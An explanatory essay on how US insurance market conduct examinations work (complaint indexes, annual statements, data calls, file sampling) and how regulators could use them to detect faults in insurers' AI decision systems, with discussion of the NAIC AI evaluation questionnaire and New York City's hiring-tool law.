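# What unannounced regulatory examinations can reveal about deployed AI decision systems

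## What a market conduct examination is, and what changes when software decides

A market conduct examination is an insurance regulator's review of how an insurer treats its customers. Examiners look at how the company sells policies, sets prices, settles claims and answers complaints, mostly by reading the company's own files. In the United States, the states regulate insurance, and each state's insurance department runs its own examinations. The departments coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose *Market Regulation Handbook* is their common manual. The 2017 edition covers the procedure in detail. The handbook is only guidance until a state adopts it, as Washington State did in a 2007 rule, *Washington Administrative Code 284-37-020*.

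Insurers now leave some of these decisions to AI decision systems, software that makes or largely determines decisions about individual people using a learned model, whose rules come from past data rather than from a programmer. Lenders and employers use such systems too. Anyone who wants to check one from outside has to decide whom to examine, what to ask for, which cases to read, and how many errors are too many. Insurance examiners have worked on these questions since the 1970s, and insurance regulators have started to adapt to AI. According to NAIC's *Market Conduct Regulation* (2025), one of their working groups was drafting guidance for examiners on AI-driven underwriting, the decision whether to insure someone and on what terms. Connecticut has since proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims, and insurers there would need a way to halt unauthorized AI actions (Rodriguez,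 *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, 2026).

A market conduct examination is separate from a solvency examination, in which the regulator checks whether the insurer has enough money to meet its obligations. Solvency applies to the company as a whole, so other states can usually rely on the insurer's home state to assess it, but conduct varies by product and place. NAIC gives the example of a regional claims manager whose habits affect only one region. An insurer in excellent financial health can therefore fail a market conduct examination, and a clean result for its car insurance is weak evidence about its conduct in health insurance.

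Before about 1970, state regulators did little of this beyond "rate examinations", which checked that insurers charged the prices they had filed. Illinois began separate market conduct examinations in 1969 according to NAIC, or in 1970 according to PwC's *Insurance Market Conduct Examination Public Policy Review* (2000), a study for a foundation that informs state legislators. In 1971 NAIC hired the consultants McKinsey & Company to study both kinds of supervision, and their final report in 1974 led to the first examiners' handbook in 1975. McKinsey wanted regulators to choose which companies to examine largely from complaints, and did not recommend routine visits. An industry advisory committee wanted routine visits, because a company that regulators single out looks guilty. In March 2026 the regulators appointed a working group to modernize the system, according to NAIC's *Market Regulation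 and Consumer Affairs (D) Committee Meeting Summary Report* (2026). The insurers' trade association NAMIC reported that draft recommendations were scheduled for November.

The examiners are department employees, self-employed contractors or staff of specialist firms. An examiner-in-charge leads the team, which should include people who know the functions under review. Some departments lack such people. In NAIC's survey of 2014 data, a little over 65 percent of its member jurisdictions carried out market conduct reviews.

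The company under examination commonly pays the bill, and insurers have disliked this from the start. The advisory committee of the 1970s wanted general state revenue to cover the cost. PwC quotes its fear that spending would otherwise be "controlled only by the aggressiveness of the department". In *Market Conduct Annual Statement*, NAMIC still dismisses many examinations as little more than "fishing expeditions". The law firm Carlton Fields reports in *A New Playbook for Market Conduct* that one commenter told the 2026 working group that contract examiners can cost more than the fines at issue. To contain costs, the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL) wrote a template statute, the *Market Conduct Surveillance Model Law* (2006), under which the company sees a budget beforehand and overruns may not exceed 10 percent. But billing the company allows a department with little money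 of its own to afford a long examination.

### The stages of an examination

The work starts with market analysis in the department's own offices. Analysts search complaints, annual statistics, price filings and earlier examinations for companies that stand out, for instance because their share of complaints exceeds their share of the market. NAIC lists nineteen possible reasons for an examination, including new management, a news report and the time since the last visit. Under NCOIL's model law, the regulator can first try steps short of an examination, such as letters, interviews or written questions.

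If the suspicion remains, the department calls the examination. Staff write down the justification, set the scope by product, function and month, and enter the examination in a database that other states can see. A comprehensive examination covers all of the company's business practices, while a target examination covers one product or practice, such as denied claims. Some examiners work at the company, and others work at the department from documents the company sends. The company normally gets a letter at least 60 days before the examination and names a coordinator to work with the examiners.

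The examiners then send a data request for a list of every item of one kind in the period, such as every claim the company denied during the year, with standard fields for claim number, dates, amount and reason code. This complete set is the population, and whatever the examiners later conclude from a sample applies only to the population they sampled. They can compare the population's totals with the company's financial statements to see whether anything is missing. The standard fields leave out adjusters' free-text notes on how they arrived at a figure. These notes are bulky, and examiners read them later, in the file.

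Examiners can rarely read every file, so they draw a random sample and mark each file pass or fail against a legal standard, such as whether the company answered the claimant within the deadline. They often start with a small sample and draw a larger one only if the first leaves doubt. A computer can run some checks, such as counting the days between two recorded dates, on every file.

When an examiner sees an apparent violation, she writes it up on what the trade calls a "crit" sheet, which identifies the file, the error and, where relevant, the rule. The company must explain or acknowledge the error within a set time, and its reply goes into the record with the criticism. This protects the company if the examiner has hastily judged a file that was missing a document, and it forces someone at the company to account for an individual decision.

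The company should receive a draft report within 60 days of the end of the examination, and then has 30 days to comment. The department has another 30 days to settle disputes and finish the text, after which the company has a final 30 days to accept the report or ask for a hearing. Where the law allows, the department publishes the report, normally with the company's reply.

The examiners find the facts, and the department then decides whether to close the matter, order a re-examination, agree on an order with the company or impose a fine. According to Insurance Journal's *Florida OIR Fines PBMs $12.6 Million After Market Conduct Exams* (2026), Florida fined 12 pharmacy benefit managers (firms that run prescription drug coverage for health plans) after a year of such examinations.

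### When errors become a "general business practice"

All insurers make mistakes, and regulators have never tried to punish every mistake. Under the unfair-practices laws that many states have based on the NAIC's model, a company commits a violation only if it does something prohibited "with such frequency to indicate a general business practice". Other laws have no such threshold, and each sale of insurance without a license, for example, can be a violation.

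According to PwC, examiners using the first handbook could find a general business practice in two ways. They could show that the company made an error significantly more often than an acceptable standard allowed. They could also trace the problem to a company policy or a regularly followed procedure, rather than an unintentional error, in which case it counted "regardless of its frequency."

The 2017 edition emphasizes how often errors occur. An error rate above 7 percent for claims, or 10 percent for other matters, raises a presumption of a general business practice. States may set their own method, as Maryland has done for life and health claims in the Code of Maryland Regulations' *General Business Practices*. In practice, examiners seem to depart from the benchmark. Carlton Fields reports that insurers complained about this to the 2026 working group.

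### Notice, and three kinds of surprise

This procedure does not depend on surprise. Insurance regulators usually announce examinations, and the unannounced ones, which they also call "no-knock" examinations, follow much the same steps. A regulator of AI systems could copy the procedure and always give notice, or could make surprise visits and follow a different procedure, so evidence that the file review works does not show that surprise works.

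A regulator can surprise a company by withholding the date of the visit, the files that examiners will draw, or the test cases, which are made-up or altered cases that examiners run through a system to see how it handles them.

Hiding the date of an examination limits what a company can change before the examiners arrive, but hiding the choice of files matters even when the date is public. A company that knows in March which 100 claims the examiners will read in May has two months to tidy them up. NAIC lets examiners choose files before they arrive but asks for precautions to keep those files undisturbed. An unannounced visit achieves little if company staff pick the files after the examiners arrive. NAIC warns about "pull lists", shortlists produced by the company's programmers that could leave out a whole postal area or two weeks in May.

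Test cases rarely come up when examiners read old files, but they become important when examiners test a running system. Keeping them secret is important too, because a supplier who has seen the test cases can adjust the system to get them right without changing how it handles anything else.

### What changes when software decides

A hypothetical insurer uses an AI system to decide 50,000 claims a year. The system wrongly denies 600 of the 1,000 claims in one unusual class and makes no other errors. Its error rate is 1.2 percent overall (600 out of 50,000) but 60 percent within that class.

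Suppose instead that 50 human adjusters had made the 600 errors. Each would average 12 a year, probably scattered over many types of claim and with many causes. The software's 600 errors all come from a single fault. This helps an examiner who finds it, because understanding one of the files largely explains the other 599, and one repair stops the errors. But 98 of every 100 files are for claims that the system handles perfectly, and an examiner who reads only those will see no sign of the fault.

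The same fault can also affect every state where the insurer runs the system, and regulators already have trouble getting insurers to fix a fault in other states after one state finds it. According to minutes from NAIC (2026), Nelson, a state insurance director, asked what incentive insurers could have to make those fixes. Another participant, Brown, replied that companies would be more willing to check themselves and make repairs across states if they could report their own faults without risking fines.

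Examinations are also slow enough that the model may change before they finish. With 60 days' notice, eleven weeks of fieldwork (the length that NAIC's sample checklist has room for) and the full 150 days from the end of fieldwork to the company's last answer, an examination takes 287 days. A supplier who updates the model every month will have replaced it nine times by then. The findings would still be good grounds for paying the 600 people, but poor evidence of how the current version behaves.

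Examiners go on site partly to learn "how and why specific cases were handled as they were", according to the NAIC. A human adjuster's notes give the reasons, and the adjuster can be there to answer a criticism. A learned model may leave only a score or the word "deny", with no written reason. The nearest substitute is a full decision record: the inputs, the model version, its output, any change a person made, and the notice sent to the claimant. If the company never stored these, examiners can't obtain them, whether or not the examination was announced.

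The insurer may not own the model either. NCOIL defines a third-party model as one from an entity outside the insurer's corporate control, and an insurer that rents one may have a record of every decision without being able to explain any of them. In the 2026 discussions that Carlton Fields summarizes, regulators said the insurer stays responsible and must give examiners meaningful access. Some commenters argued that insurers should not be forced to hand over a vendor's source code or trade secrets. An examiner can see that a denial was wrong without source code, but tracing 600 wrong denials to one cause is much harder without the vendor's help.

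Whether the invented insurer has a "general business practice" of wrongly denying claims depends on the test. The error rate over all claims is 1.2 percent, far below the 7 percent benchmark, so an examiner who looked only at that rate would pass the company. If the examiner defines the population as the unusual class, which NAIC permits so long as the conclusion stays within that class, the rate is 60 percent, far above the benchmark, and the presumption applies. The choice of population makes no difference under the older test of cause, because the company applies the same software in the same way to every claim, which looks like a regularly followed procedure.

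A lawyer for the company would answer that nobody intended the result and that the 1975 text excluded unintentional errors. The objection has some force because a software fault is both a procedure and a mistake. But that text distinguished a company's settled way of working from slips by its staff, and an error repeated 600 times a year is not a slip in that sense. The company's case is weaker still if it has received complaints from the class and left the system unchanged.

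## Choosing whom to examine: complaints, annual statistics and data calls

Almost every state licenses more than 1,000 insurers, according to the NAIC, so a department has to choose which companies to examine. With AI systems, this choice could matter more than anything the examiners do later, because even a careful file review can't find faulty software at a company the department never picks.

Analysts begin with a "baseline analysis" of every company selling one kind of insurance in the state. They first drop companies too small for their numbers to be informative. NAIC suggests keeping any company with at least 1 percent of the market, $100,000 in premiums or five complaints. A prioritization tool that NAIC released in 2006 then ranks the rest by a weighted score based on complaints, financial results, past examinations and penalties. Regulators set the weights themselves, though experiments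 on targeting inspections offer another way to choose them. An analyst then checks NAIC's databases for an innocent explanation for companies near the top. If she finds none, she searches more widely, including the company's website and other agencies' records. She can do this without contacting the company, so it gets no warning that an examination may follow.

Some of the NAIC's warning signs, such as heavy reliance on outside firms or doubts about data systems, would fit an insurer that has recently started using software to make decisions. But many insurers rely on outside firms, and a learned model can be wrong about one class of claim even when the data systems it runs on are sound.

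### The complaint index

NAIC calls complaints "the single most useful source of currently available data" for this work. A complaint is any written expression of dissatisfaction with a regulated company or person. It becomes a "confirmed" complaint if the department finds a violation or concludes that the company was in error. The complaint index compares a company's share of confirmed complaints with its share of the market:

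complaint index = (company's complaints ÷ all companies' complaints) ÷ (company's premiums ÷ all companies' premiums)

An index of 1 is average. NAIC illustrates the formula with three invented health insurers that make up a whole market. (The handbook's text at one point gives Insurer C 10 complaints, but its calculations use 20.)

| | Insurer A | Insurer B | Insurer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed complaints | 500 | 150 | 20 |
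| Premiums | $50 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Policies | 5,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Index based on premiums | 0.91 | 1.37 | 1.82 |
| Index based on policies | 0.97 | 1.46 | 0.39 |

Insurer B has 22.4 percent of the complaints and 16.4 percent of the premiums, so its complaint index, the ratio of the two, is 1.37. Insurer C looks worst of the three when complaints are compared with premiums and best when they are compared with the number of policies, because its policies cost $2,000 on average and the others' cost $10,000. The index is also very unstable for small companies. NAIC mentions one whose index exceeded two million because it had a single complaint and $1 in reported premiums.

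Suppose the hypothetical insurer with 600 wrongly denied claims normally has 20 confirmed complaints a year and an index of 1.0. If 1 percent of the 600 people complain and the department upholds every complaint, the insurer has 26 complaints and its index rises to about 1.3 (slightly less, because the six complaints also add to the market's total). That is lower than Insurer B's index, and the increase could easily be due to chance. If a company averages 20 complaints a year and they arrive independently, it will get 26 or more in about one year in nine even when nothing is wrong. To double the index, 20 of the 600 people, or 3.3 percent, would have to complain.

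An analyst who read the six complaints would probably do better than one who only counted them, since six people with the same unusual kind of claim received the same refusal. NAIC wants complaint staff to report sudden clusters, but its example is ten new complaints in a week about the same product or practice, and six in a year falls far short of that. The national complaint database has codes for the type of coverage, the reason for the complaint and how it ended, but the 2017 edition's list of fields includes nothing to indicate whether software made the decision. Someone would have to spot the connection by reading the letters. This would take few resources, and a department worried about AI could reasonably start there.

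### How many people complain at all

The 1 percent is an assumption. Health insurance offers some evidence on the real rate, because many health insurers have to report appeals, in which a customer asks the insurer to reconsider a refusal. KFF, a health policy research organization, analyzed these reports in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). It found that insurers selling through HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for individual health plans, denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks. Customers appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, or about 0.3 percent. The insurers upheld roughly two thirds of the appealed denials. At least 5,881 cases then went to an outside reviewer.

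People appeal far more often in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's own health insurance for older and disabled Americans. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers refused, in full or in part, 4.1 million requests for prior authorization, which is an insurer's approval before treatment. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the refusals, and 80.7 percent of the appeals succeeded at least partly. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), which covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, reports lower success rates for 2025: 67 percent in Medicare Advantage, 47 percent in Medicaid managed care (private plans for people on low incomes) and 43 percent in the federal marketplace.

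The 80.7 percent does not establish that most of the refusals nobody appealed were wrong too. People with a strong case are presumably more likely to appeal, and some win only because they supply a document that was missing the first time. Similarly, not everyone who accepted a marketplace denial had a good claim. A quarter of the reasons that insurers gave for denials were administrative, a category that includes duplicate claims, which few patients would have any reason to appeal.

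As a rough guide, of 600 people wrongly denied, about two would appeal at the marketplace rate and 69 at the Medicare Advantage rate. Complaining to a regulator is a separate step, and many people don't know that anyone outside the company can help. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, only 40 percent of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. Among insured adults who had a problem with their insurance in the past year, one in ten had filed a formal appeal. So for ordinary claims, the assumption that 1 percent would complain to the regulator may well be too high.

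Telling a claimant that software denied her claim would probably affect complaints less than one might think, because she already knows that she wasn't paid and can complain about that. But she can't see that 599 other people got the same answer, so a systematic fault looks to her like a single disappointing decision. Pricing mistakes are harder to notice, because a customer overcharged by a model sees only her own price. NAIC makes a similar point about older kinds of violation. If a company fails to disclose something, customers may never complain, because they don't know that they had a right to it.

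Job applicants may know least of all. In Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), Schellmann, a critic of New York City's hiring law, says job-seekers are "none the wiser" because they are rejected, hear nothing or get another interview without learning why.

### A city that waited for complaints

New York City has in effect tested whether complaints are enough. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission a yearly independent "bias audit", publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The audit compares how often the tool favors people of different sexes and races. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mostly by waiting for complaints.

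The department told Columbia News Service in September 2024 that it had received no complaints under New York City's Local Law 144. An IT company's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, puts the total at two in two years.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account, the audit called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The auditors had tried to complain themselves, by calling the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools. Three quarters of the test calls never reached the department. One caller heard that she should take her complaint to the employer she was complaining about, as Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144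 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report. (Their consultancy sells audit services to employers, so it gains from stricter enforcement.)

The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies posted the results. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

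The gap between one and 17 may shrink if anyone investigates the 17 fully, which the city has declined to do. It also doesn't account for employers that published no audit, since all 32 companies came from lists of those that had. Researchers at Cornell University checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had disclosed anything, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). But the other 373 weren't necessarily breaking the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. An employer that has posted nothing may be hiding a violation or may have no covered tool, and an outsider can't tell which. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law, takes its title from this problem.

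The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. According to Timko and Schmidt, it accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. But if the department doesn't know why complaints are rare, it can't treat their rarity as evidence that employers are obeying the law.

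New York is an unfavorable case for judging how well complaints reveal problems, because the law was new and the phone line didn't work. Insurance departments have handled complaints for decades and would presumably route calls better. But even a working phone line would probably not have revealed the 17 problems, because few rejected applicants would check whether an employer's auditor was independent. Finding those problems took someone who knew what to look for and read the documents without waiting for a complaint.

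### Annual statistics

Regulators also collect data whether or not anyone complains. Every spring, insurers in many lines of business file a Market Conduct Annual Statement covering the previous year's claims, cancellations, lawsuits and complaints, including how many claims they denied. The system started in 1991 with car insurance claims, and NAIC counted 49 participating jurisdictions by the 2017 edition of the handbook. Health insurers now file as well, but only state regulators see the full health data, according to KFF.

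These statistics would do little better than complaints at exposing the 600 denials. Suppose one claim in ten deserves refusal. A sound system would deny 5,000 of the insurer's 50,000 claims, and the faulty one denies 5,600, which raises the denial rate from 10 percent to 11.2 percent. Marketplace health insurers' denial rates for in-network claims ranged from 3 to 36 percent in 2024, so a rate of 11.2 percent would not stand out to anyone searching for outliers in a similar market.

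Financial results are no more sensitive. NAIC advises analysts to ask questions when an insurer's loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes to claims, is unusually low, since the company may be refusing claims it should pay. If the 600 claims were of average size, refusing them would lower a loss ratio of 70 percent to about 69 percent.

### Data calls

The fault doesn't show up in the annual statement because the statement combines the faulty class with everything else. A regulator who wants more detail can issue a data call, which requires many companies to submit the same data in the same format by a set date. A data call goes to the whole market, so an insurer that receives one learns nothing about whether it will be examined.

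State regulators issued a data call for homeowners insurance in March 2026. NAIC's *State Insurance Regulators Issue Nationwide Homeowners Market Data Call* (2026) describes it as the most comprehensive collection of homeowners policy data in the United States. In the draft template that NAIC circulated in 2025, insurers report totals for each combination of year, ZIP code, policy form, and new or renewed policies. The totals cover premiums, coverage limits, deductibles, cancellations, nonrenewals and discounts for protecting the home against damage. Insurers also report the number and amount of claims paid, split by causes such as fire, hail and water.

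The template suits its purpose of studying the price and availability of homeowners insurance, but it would be nearly useless for finding the 600 denials because it has no column for denied claims, appeals or the use of AI. The insurer would report 44,400 paid claims instead of 45,000, and an analyst couldn't distinguish that from a year with slightly better weather.

A data call on AI decisions would need different columns, preferably with one row per decision:

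| Field | What an analyst could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Type of claim, cause of loss and place | Whether denials concentrate in one class |
| Time of decision | When a denial rate changed |
| Model version | Whether the change coincided with an update |
| Outcome and reason | How often the insurer denied claims, and on what grounds |
| Human override | How often staff changed the system's output, and in which direction |
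| Appeal | How often claimants contested a denial |
| Appeal result | How often the insurer turned out to be wrong |

The first row is easy to forget, but without it, an analyst who had the model version and time of every decision would still see only an overall denial rate of 11.2 percent. With it, she can calculate the rate for each class. Of the 1,000 claims in the unusual class, the system correctly denied 100 and wrongly denied another 600, so the denial rate there is 70 percent, compared with 10 percent everywhere else. If the true rate in a class of 1,000 claims were 10 percent, chance alone would rarely push the observed rate above 13 percent.

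If an update introduced the fault, the pattern is even clearer, because the denial rate for that class jumps from 10 to 70 percent on the day the model version changes. If the insurer had instead stopped covering this kind of loss, the rate would rise gradually, because insurers usually change coverage when a policy renews, and renewals fall throughout the year. An examiner would still have to read some of the files to be sure that the denials were wrong.

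The override and appeal columns are harder to interpret. If employees almost never reverse the system's denials, the system may be very good, or the employees may be approving whatever it suggests. Appeals would help a great deal if claimants behaved like Medicare Advantage patients, because the 700 denials in the class would then lead to about 80 appeals, most of them justified, compared with two at the marketplace rate. The jump in the denial rate would be visible even if nobody appealed.

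All this assumes that the columns can separate the faulty class from other claims. If the system wrongly denies claims whose repair estimate arrived as a photograph, and no column records the estimate's format, the 600 denials will be scattered across many types of claim and may raise the denial rate in each by only a point or two. Analysts can group claims only by the data they thought to request, and it's hard to know beforehand which features of a claim will lead a learned model to make errors.

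KFF reports that governments have begun to collect roughly this kind of data about prior authorization. In 2025 Massachusetts made insurers submit counts of requests by type of service. It then banned prior authorization for various services, including some that had many requests and high approval rates. The federal Medicare agency is running a voluntary pilot of service-level reporting, which the administration intends to make mandatory from 2027. A bill in Congress would also make Medicare Advantage plans report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI. State insurance regulators have a questionnaire about companies' AI systems, but it collects companies' descriptions of their systems rather than records of their decisions.

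### Burden and data quality

Insurers would object to the cost, with some reason. A 2024 homeowners data call asked for more than 70 data points and gave companies 90 days to answer, according to Carrier Management (2024). Regulators have since postponed some proposed fields, such as the size of the house, and excused companies with less than $50,000 in homeowners premiums, according to Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Fall Meeting Update*. A data call on AI could use a similar threshold and accept monthly totals by claim type and model version, which would be enough to show the jump from 10 to 70 percent. An insurer that logs its system's decisions could produce these totals fairly cheaply. An insurer whose vendor keeps the logs would have more trouble, and a regulator would probably want to know about that.

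Delay is a more serious problem. The 2026 homeowners call covers 2018 to 2025, with data due by June 15, 2026 and a public report due in early 2027, according to ProgramBusiness' *NAIC Launches Nationwide Homeowners Data Call as Market Pressures Intensify*. Regulators would therefore first see a fault from January 2025 about 17 months later. Collecting data every quarter would shorten the delay, but companies would have four times as many deadlines. The best compromise may be frequent reports with very few columns.

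Poor data could also make the exercise worthless. Health insurers had to publish prior authorization statistics for the first time in 2026, and KFF found them hard to use. Insurers only had to give percentages, so a company reporting that 0 percent of appeals succeeded may have rejected every appeal or received none. Some reported response times in hours and others in days. KFF couldn't find one large insurer's marketplace figures. Most of these problems come from loose instructions, and a compulsory template with counts and fixed units would fix them. A federal proposal from 2026 would require counts.

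Comparisons between companies can mislead even when the data are accurate. For example, insurers that require prior authorization for more services tend to deny a smaller share of requests, so a low denial rate doesn't show that a company is generous. This problem matters less when looking for a fault like the one behind the 600 denials, because the analyst compares claim types and successive model versions within one company.

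Companies might also avoid the AI data call by classifying decisions as human because an employee clicked "approve". Employers can escape New York's law in the same way, by giving the tool less formal weight. Regulators could remove the incentive by collecting data on every decision, whoever made it, and recording the system's output and the final outcome in separate columns.

Insurers may still give false or careless answers. The NAIC warns about this where states ask insurers to report complaints against themselves, because companies that give themselves the benefit of the doubt can look better than companies that disclose everything. A department can compare the totals with the annual statement, but a company that mislabels its claim types would pass that check. To catch the mislabeling, examiners would have to compare some rows of the submission with the company's own decision records.

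## Asking a company about its AI system and its suppliers

A regulator needs to know which AI systems a company has, what they decide and who built them before she can design a data call or choose files to read. State insurance regulators have written a questionnaire to find out. In mid-2026 they renamed it from the AI Systems Evaluation Tool to the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to reduce confusion about its purpose, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*. It isn't a law, and a company that completes it gets no certificate or rating. Regulators can use it in a market conduct examination, in a solvency examination or on its own, and each state can change the questions.

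The questionnaire is based on the Model Bulletin, which NAIC adopted in December 2023 as a template for notices from state insurance departments to insurers. Departments use the notices to remind insurers that existing laws, including those on unfair claims practices, cover decisions that involve AI, and to describe the written program of controls they expect insurers to have. The notices create no new law. Mills (2026) reports in *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* that 23 states and Washington, D.C. had adopted the bulletin by early 2026.

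### The four exhibits

Version 5.0 of the questionnaire, which NAIC (2026) released at the end of August, has four parts, called exhibits. Regulators can start with Exhibit A and stop there if the company uses little AI or uses it only for things they aren't examining.

In Exhibit A, the company counts its AI systems in 13 business areas, such as marketing, underwriting, claims and fraud detection. It also counts the models of each type that directly affect consumers and describes their uses. Regulators can request an inventory with the name, purpose and risk level of each model. The hypothetical insurer with 600 wrong denials would list one system under claims. An analyst would then know that software decides claims there, which she could not have learned from the complaint index or the annual statement.

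The count may be too low even if nobody lies. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a company that rates insurers' financial strength, told the regulators in August 2026 that companies gradually come to rely on AI tools. A trial goes well, more employees start using the tool, and the company notices only later that it never updated its procedures. An examiner could check the count against the company's software contracts and payments to suppliers, and ask a few claims handlers to show her which programs they use.

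A company can also place a system in a category that attracts few questions. Under the definitions in version 5.0, a model can have a direct consumer impact if it makes a decision or suggests one to an employee, but not if it only provides information. Imsirovic mentioned that insurers use AI to summarize claims for adjusters. A summary would usually count as information, but an adjuster who reads only the summary may well refuse a valid claim if it omits the crucial document. An examiner should therefore ask to see the adjuster's screen and ask how often adjusters open the original file.

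Exhibit B covers governance, and regulators can send it as open questions or as a checklist. The checklist has 16 items, including legal compliance, staff training, complaints about AI and oversight of suppliers. For each item, the company cites the document and page where its program covers it. The open questions go into more detail about systems that affect consumers. The company should say whether a person is involved, whether the system handles a high volume of transactions, how staff find and resolve errors, and whether the company cut jobs when it introduced the system.

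These answers are most useful in combination. Suppose the hypothetical insurer replies that an employee approves every decision, and that job cuts have left one person doing all of this work. If she works 1,760 hours a year, she has about two minutes for each of the 50,000 claims. An examiner could work this out from the company's answers and then ask what she can check in that time.

Imsirovic said that insurers most consistently tell him a human is "in the loop", but they mostly say so in conversation and he has seen little documentation. He suggested that a company should be able to show a case in which someone challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. But almost any company could find one good case among 50,000. The examiner would do better to request a list of every decision that staff changed and choose some to read. Imsirovic also told regulators that "a dashboard that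 never changes anything is weak evidence". Better evidence would be a dated warning from the monitoring system and a record of what the company did next, such as adding human review.

Exhibit C has 15 questions about each high-risk model. Some of the answers would help an examiner who suspects a fault, provided that she can verify them:

| Answer | What it could reveal | Proof to request |
|---|---|---|
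| Version and implementation date | Whether the model changed recently | The log of updates, from the supplier if necessary |
| Last test date | Whether anyone tested the version now in use | The full test report, with its version number |
| Known limitations | Which claims the system should not decide | The rule that sends those claims to a person, and some examples |
| Who built the model and whether the insurer can modify it | Whether the insurer could repair a fault itself | The supplier's contract |
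| Legal or regulatory action over the model | Whether another state has already found a problem | The order or correspondence |

If a supplier updates its model every month and the company last tested it in March, the answers the company submits in September will describe a model that the supplier has since replaced six times. Even a recent version number is not enough, because a system also includes written instructions, tools and the information it retrieves. Imsirovic cited tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models did 59 percent better at simulated cyberattacks when given ten times the computing budget, with no retraining. An insurer could likewise change how its system handles claims by rewriting the instructions, and still truthfully report that the model is the same.

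Test results can mislead too. If the hypothetical insurer tested its system on 500 randomly chosen claims, about ten would come from the unusual class, and the system would wrongly deny six of them. The company could honestly report 98.8 percent accuracy. To find the fault, an examiner would need separate results for each class of claim, and far more than ten test claims from each small class.

The company decides which models are high-risk, although regulators can ask how it decided. Exhibit C mentions models that could cause unlawful outcomes for consumers, so a careful insurer would include its claims system. But some of the definitions come from solvency work and don't fit consumer harm well. Version 5.0 defines materiality as a dollar amount that would influence an examiner's view of the insurer's financial position, and inherent risk as the risk of economic loss or inaccurate financial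 reporting. If the 600 wrongly denied claims averaged $5,000, the denials would save the insurer $3 million a year, before any lawsuits. The regulators also deleted an earlier definition of the degree of potential harm to consumers, which no question used, when they could have kept it and added a question.

Exhibit D lists 24 kinds of data, such as driving behavior, job history, social media and facial recognition, and regulators can specify others. The company says which kinds its models use and whether each comes from inside the company or from a supplier. The answers could reveal data that the law forbids for a model's purpose, or data that might stand in for race or disability. They could also point to faults that a data call would miss. If the system wrongly denies claims whose repair estimates arrived as photographs, an entry under "image/video analysis" would give an examiner a reason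 to read those claims separately. To check the company's answers, she could ask for a data dictionary, which lists and explains every field, and compare it with the inputs stored in some decision records.

### The pilot

Twelve states piloted the questionnaire from March to September 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Some used it within a conduct or solvency examination they had already planned, and others sent it separately. They focused on insurers based in their own states. Before the pilot began, Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that ten companies were due to take part.

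According to NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026), the regulators wanted to learn whether the questionnaire helped insurers explain their controls and helped regulators understand them. They also hoped to improve the questions, identify gaps in their own training and develop recommendations for examinations. They did not aim to find out whether companies with good answers make fewer mistakes. Checking this might have taken little extra work in states that used the questionnaire within a market conduct examination, since examiners there may read claim files anyway and could compare the error rates with the answers.

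The published results are about the questionnaire, not the companies. The regulators clarified several definitions, asked explicitly for a model inventory, and added questions on how insurers oversee suppliers' models and make AI decisions explainable. Florida's representative, Crockett, called the pilot effective because the states had worked together so closely, but that cooperation is little evidence that the insurers' answers were accurate.

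The regulators planned to hold two more rounds of public comment in the fall and then consider adopting version 7.0 at their national meeting in November 2026. It is unclear whether they adopted it.

### Objections from insurers and consumer representatives

The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), a trade association, has objected throughout to regulators using one questionnaire for both conduct and solvency examinations. Gyger, Leifer and Bayerle (2025), writing for the ACLI in *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0*, argue that the two have different purposes, timetables and legal authority. The regulators kept a single questionnaire but put consumer and financial effects in separate columns, and they told examiners to drop whatever a particular examination doesn't need. The ACLI seems to have a point, because the solvency definitions fit wrongly denied claims poorly, but separate definitions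 would probably fix this without a second questionnaire.

The ACLI also wanted stronger promises of confidentiality. Version 5.0 says states will keep the answers confidential under their own laws, and that regulators should cite those laws when they request information. Confidentiality may make companies more candid about weaknesses, but it also prevents customers and independent researchers from comparing a company's answers with their own experience.

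The regulators accepted some of the industry's suggestions for reducing the burden. They removed legal work and services for insurance agents from Exhibit A after the ACLI argued that insurers often can't see or control the AI that agents choose for themselves. They didn't agree to exclude generalized linear models, an established statistical technique that insurers often use to set prices. The ACLI considers these models transparent and well understood, and cites a European insurance regulator's analysis that found the risks come mainly from governance and business practices rather than the type of model. But much of the questionnaire is about governance and business practices, so that finding is a better reason to include the models than to exclude them. The regulators compromised by counting them separately, so that an examiner can quickly see when a company uses nothing more complex.

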